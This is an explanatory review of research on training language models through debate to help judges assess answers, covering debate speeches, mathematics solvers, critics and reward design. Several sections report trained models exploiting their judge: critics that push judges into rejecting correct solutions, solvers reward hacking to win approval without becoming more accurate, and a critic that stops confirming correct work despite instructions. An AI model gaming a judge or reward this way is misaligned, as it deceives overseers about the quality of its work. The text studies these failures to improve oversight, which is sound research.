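The four-point gain comes from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Arnesen, Rein and Michael first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. About a fifth of the speeches came from Michael and colleagues' human debaters, and the rest came from Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debater, which chose the best of 32 arguments.

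The model then debated copies of itself for two turns. At each turn, one side wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each, which produced four endings. The judge gave its confidence at each ending. A speech's score, $C$, was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side over the endings the speech led to.

These pairs of speeches were the training data for a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to write the better of two responses. Standard DPO uses only which response was better. The team also used the size of the difference, which it turned into a target probability that speech $y_0$ is better than speech $y_1$:

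$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\bigl(\gamma(C_0 - C_1)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With the team's setting of $\gamma = 7$, scores of 80% and 60% give a target of 80%, while scores of 80% and 79% give 52%. Training adjusts the model, $\pi_\theta$, so that its own preference moves towards the target. That preference depends on how much more likely each speech has become than it was under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $g_i$ is the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$, the model's preference for $y_0$ is

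$$\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(g_0 - g_1)\bigr)$$

where $\beta$ again sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

The team did this twice, each time adding 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions. The procedure never uses the correct answers.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on people's verdicts in 851 debates and 760 consultancies. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong. Before this training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with advisers 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. The team wanted a judge that was harder to persuade, so that debate would not beat consultancy merely because the judge agreed with advisers too often.

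On 433 new questions, the fully trained debater had a 67% win rate, estimated from Elo ratings, against versions from other stages of training, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated speeches. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater (p < 10⁻⁶). That is a difference of about 17 questions, which is too small to produce such a low p-value if each question had one verdict. The test presumably included repeated verdicts on the same questions, which are not independent.

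After Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained advisers in the same way, the advisers won about half of the verdicts, up from 36%. The judge did not become more accurate, so the advisers must have become more convincing by about the same amount whether their answer was right or wrong.

### Both sides, or refutation?

To find out why debate did better, the team added two versions of consultancy. In both, the judge hears a case for each answer, but neither adviser sees the other's speeches. The accuracies below are averages over all stages of training.

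| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single consultancy | One adviser's speeches, for the right answer half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's speeches in a separate session, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' speeches together | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides' speeches together, the second written after seeing the opponent's first | 77% |

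Debate leads single consultancy by nine points. Averaging two separate sessions closes four points of that gap, because a strong case for one answer can then outweigh a weak case for the other. Showing the judge both cases at once closes three more, which leaves only two points for refutation to explain. The team concluded that either the debaters did not really refute each other or the judge did not benefit when they did.

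Even those two points may come from how the speakers were trained. In a further experiment with only one turn, nobody could reply, so debate and double consultancy looked the same to the judge and differed only in that training. The judge was equally accurate with both at first, but in the second half of training it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the adviser. The difference was significant for all but the final adviser.

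Competing against an opponent in training therefore seems to produce more useful speeches, even when the opponent never replies. A claim without evidence looks weaker beside a well-supported one, so a debater gains less from making it. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had after the imitation stage, while the adviser quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely statistically significant. The debater's skills also carried over to another judge. Across stages of training, its win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the adviser. Much of what the adviser learned apparently worked only on the judge it was trained with.

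The results also give less reason to worry that debate helps least on questions the debaters would get wrong. When allowed to choose which answer to defend, the imitation-stage debater chose correctly on 66% of questions. On those questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time in debate and 73.5% in single consultancy. On the others, it was right 65.7% and 56.7% of the time, respectively. In both groups, debate led by nine percentage points and accuracy rose with debater skill.

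### A judge that rejected correct solutions

Wells and colleagues used mathematics problems and let the debaters choose their own answers. One copy of Qwen3-30B, the solver, wrote a solution to a competition problem, another copy criticised it, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether the solution was correct. In longer debates, the solver could reply and the critic then had another turn. For comparison, the team also trained the solver without a critic, using only the judge's verdicts, and trained it directly on the correct answers.

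The solver became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, debate training improved the solver more than training without a critic, but less than training on the answers. When a copy of Qwen3-30B was the judge, the methods gave similar results. This judge could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, so a critic could help only a little.

In the longer debates, the weak judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the critic had learned to exploit it and it rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge showed the same trend, but more slowly and less severely. The team blamed the protocol, which lets the critic speak last and rewards it whenever the judge rejects a solution, but not for being honest about a correct one.

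It may seem odd that the solver kept improving while its judge got worse. A likely explanation lies in how the training used the rewards. The solver attempted each problem eight times, and training compared each attempt's reward, $r_i$, with the average for that problem:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j$$

If the critic lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, every $A_i$ stays the same. The solver can still learn from the judge's occasional acceptances, as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. It has nothing to learn from only when the judge gives all eight attempts the same reward. The team noticed that the solver still had a reason to write its best solution but didn't test this explanation.

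These results come from a single random seed. The team says it was partly aiming for a positive result and worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic. It also didn't compare the trained critic with an untrained one, so the improvement over consultancy might not require training the critic.

### Debate and reward hacking

A second mathematics experiment found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score from the judge without doing the task better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF but takes its ratings from a model. The team overlaps with the one that compared debate across nine tasks in 2024.

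The solver and critic were the same model, one in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Working alone, the judge solved about 66% of the problems, slightly more than the solver did before training, but the solver soon overtook it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, $r$, and the critic's was $1-r$. Critics had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and lost reward for exceeding it.

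Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If a share $s$ of the solutions are correct, the judge accepts a share $a$, and a share $t$ are both correct and accepted, then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{t - sa}{\sqrt{s(1-s)\,a(1-a)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Accuracy can fall only slightly even when a judge gets much worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 70 of those and 15 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80% and its MCC is 0.40. If it later accepts 74 correct and 23 wrong solutions, its accuracy falls only to 76%, but its MCC falls to 0.17.

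Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver had learned ways to exploit the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, one of them appeared in almost all its solutions. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver kept the accuracy it had gained.

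| How the team trained the solver | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% | Fell |
| Debate | 74.7% | Held |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Roughly level |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the correct answers. The two-point gain is uncertain. The team estimates a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

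Part of the stability might come from slower training. To keep debate stable, the team used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Exploitation would probably have taken longer even with a useless critic. A run without a critic at the slower rate would show how much this matters. Slower training is less likely to explain the higher peak, since it would not by itself make the judge's votes more accurate.

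Results with a weaker judge also suggest that the arguments helped. The team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Its MCC was most stable when the solver could reply to the critic, less stable with a critic alone, and least stable with no critic. With the standard judge, a reply gave no advantage in preliminary runs. Replies may therefore be useful only when the judge is too weak to assess a critique on its own.

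### Keeping the critic in check

The critic could also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it soon won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Word limits prevented the collapse, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

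Instructions could not replace limits. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it got no reward for doing so. The same pressure helped when the team told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy rose to about its usual peak. As the team says, this is a mild test, since a prompt is probably easier to override than a goal acquired in earlier training.

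Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that a dishonest critic can be acceptable because a developer would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic's job is therefore to attack that answer as hard as possible. On this view, the judge's accuracy matters only insofar as it helps train the solver, and Wells and colleagues' solver did improve while its judge became less accurate. But a critic who wins regardless of the solution's quality gives the solver nothing to learn from, as the collapse without word limits showed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton regard the critics' attempts to exploit the judge as one of the method's main drawbacks.

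The judge may limit how much honest critics improve. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train the critic, which learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. But it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have changed its initial verdict too rarely, or responded too inconsistently, for the critic to learn from it.

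Two experiments gave different results on whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten programming problems, using best-of-N with up to 20 samples in place of training. Selecting solutions for the judge's approval made them less accurate, and adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the critic's arguments as well gave a small further gain that was not statistically significant. Ten problems are too few to settle the question, and the two findings may not conflict, because best-of-N puts less pressure on a fixed critic than training does.

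### When the judge's confidence is the reward

All four training studies turned the judge's opinion into a reward, but in different ways.

| Study | Judge | Reward | Judge's performance during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2 | Log-odds of the debater's answer | No clear link with debater skill |
| Arnesen, Rein and Michael | GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts | Probability the judge gave to the debater's name as its next words | Accuracy up four points |
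| Wells and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict on the solution | Accuracy fell in longer debates |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Share of eight votes | MCC stable for much longer than without a critic |

Some direct evidence suggests that the judge's degree of confidence makes a better reward than the verdict alone. Arnesen, Rein and Michael tried rewards based on the probability the judge assigned, its logarithm and its log-odds. All three produced debaters that won more often than one trained only on which speech did better. The plain probability worked best, and debaters trained on the logarithm or log-odds won 41% or 42% of their debates against the debater trained on it. These tests measured winning, so they don't show which reward leads to the most accurate verdicts.

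Rewarding debaters by the log-odds the judge assigns to their answer, rather than by the plain probability, gives them a much stronger reason to make the judge nearly certain. Under log-odds, moving the judge from 99% to 99.9% earns as much as moving it from 50% to 91%. Under plain probability, the first change earns 0.9 percentage points and the second earns 41. Model judges have often been least reliable when they are extremely confident.

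No training study has varied the judge's calibration while keeping its accuracy fixed, so the effect of calibration can only be inferred. Suppose an overconfident judge doubles all its log-odds. Where a calibrated judge would give two final speeches 60% and 70%, this judge gives 69% and 84%. Where a calibrated judge would give 90% and 95%, it gives 98.8% and 99.7%. The better speech still scores higher in each pair, but under Arnesen, Rein and Michael's formula, the training target for preferring the better speech rises from 67% to 74% in the first pair and falls from 59% to 52% in the second. The debater would learn faster from middling arguments and get little training signal for improving strong ones.

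Miscalibration does more harm when a debater can control it. Let $e$ be the log-odds that the evidence supports for answer A, and let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the extra push each side gets from anything that sways the judge without bearing on the truth. The judge's log-odds are then

$$e + b_A - b_B$$

When two copies of a model have the same role, they can learn the same tricks, and their effects on the judge tend to cancel. A single adviser has no opponent to offset its influence. A solver and a critic have different roles, so one may become much better than the other at exploiting the judge. If the critic does, the judge will doubt correct solutions as well as wrong ones, as Wells and colleagues' judge did.

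Repeated voting would not remove this problem, because a judge who makes the same mistake eight times gives a wrong solution the full reward.

Training models to win a judge's approval can raise that approval without making their answers more accurate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics without an opponent, using a model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. By the end, at least 74% of all solutions were therefore wrong but accepted by the judge.

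Good calibration before training may not last either, because the arguments change. Arnesen, Rein and Michael's judge was well calibrated on transcripts from people and GPT-4 models. When first tested with their Llama adviser, the judge picked the adviser's answer only 36% of the time, although that answer was right half the time. The team suspects the judge picked it too rarely because the adviser was less skilled than the speakers in the judge's training data or wrote differently from them.
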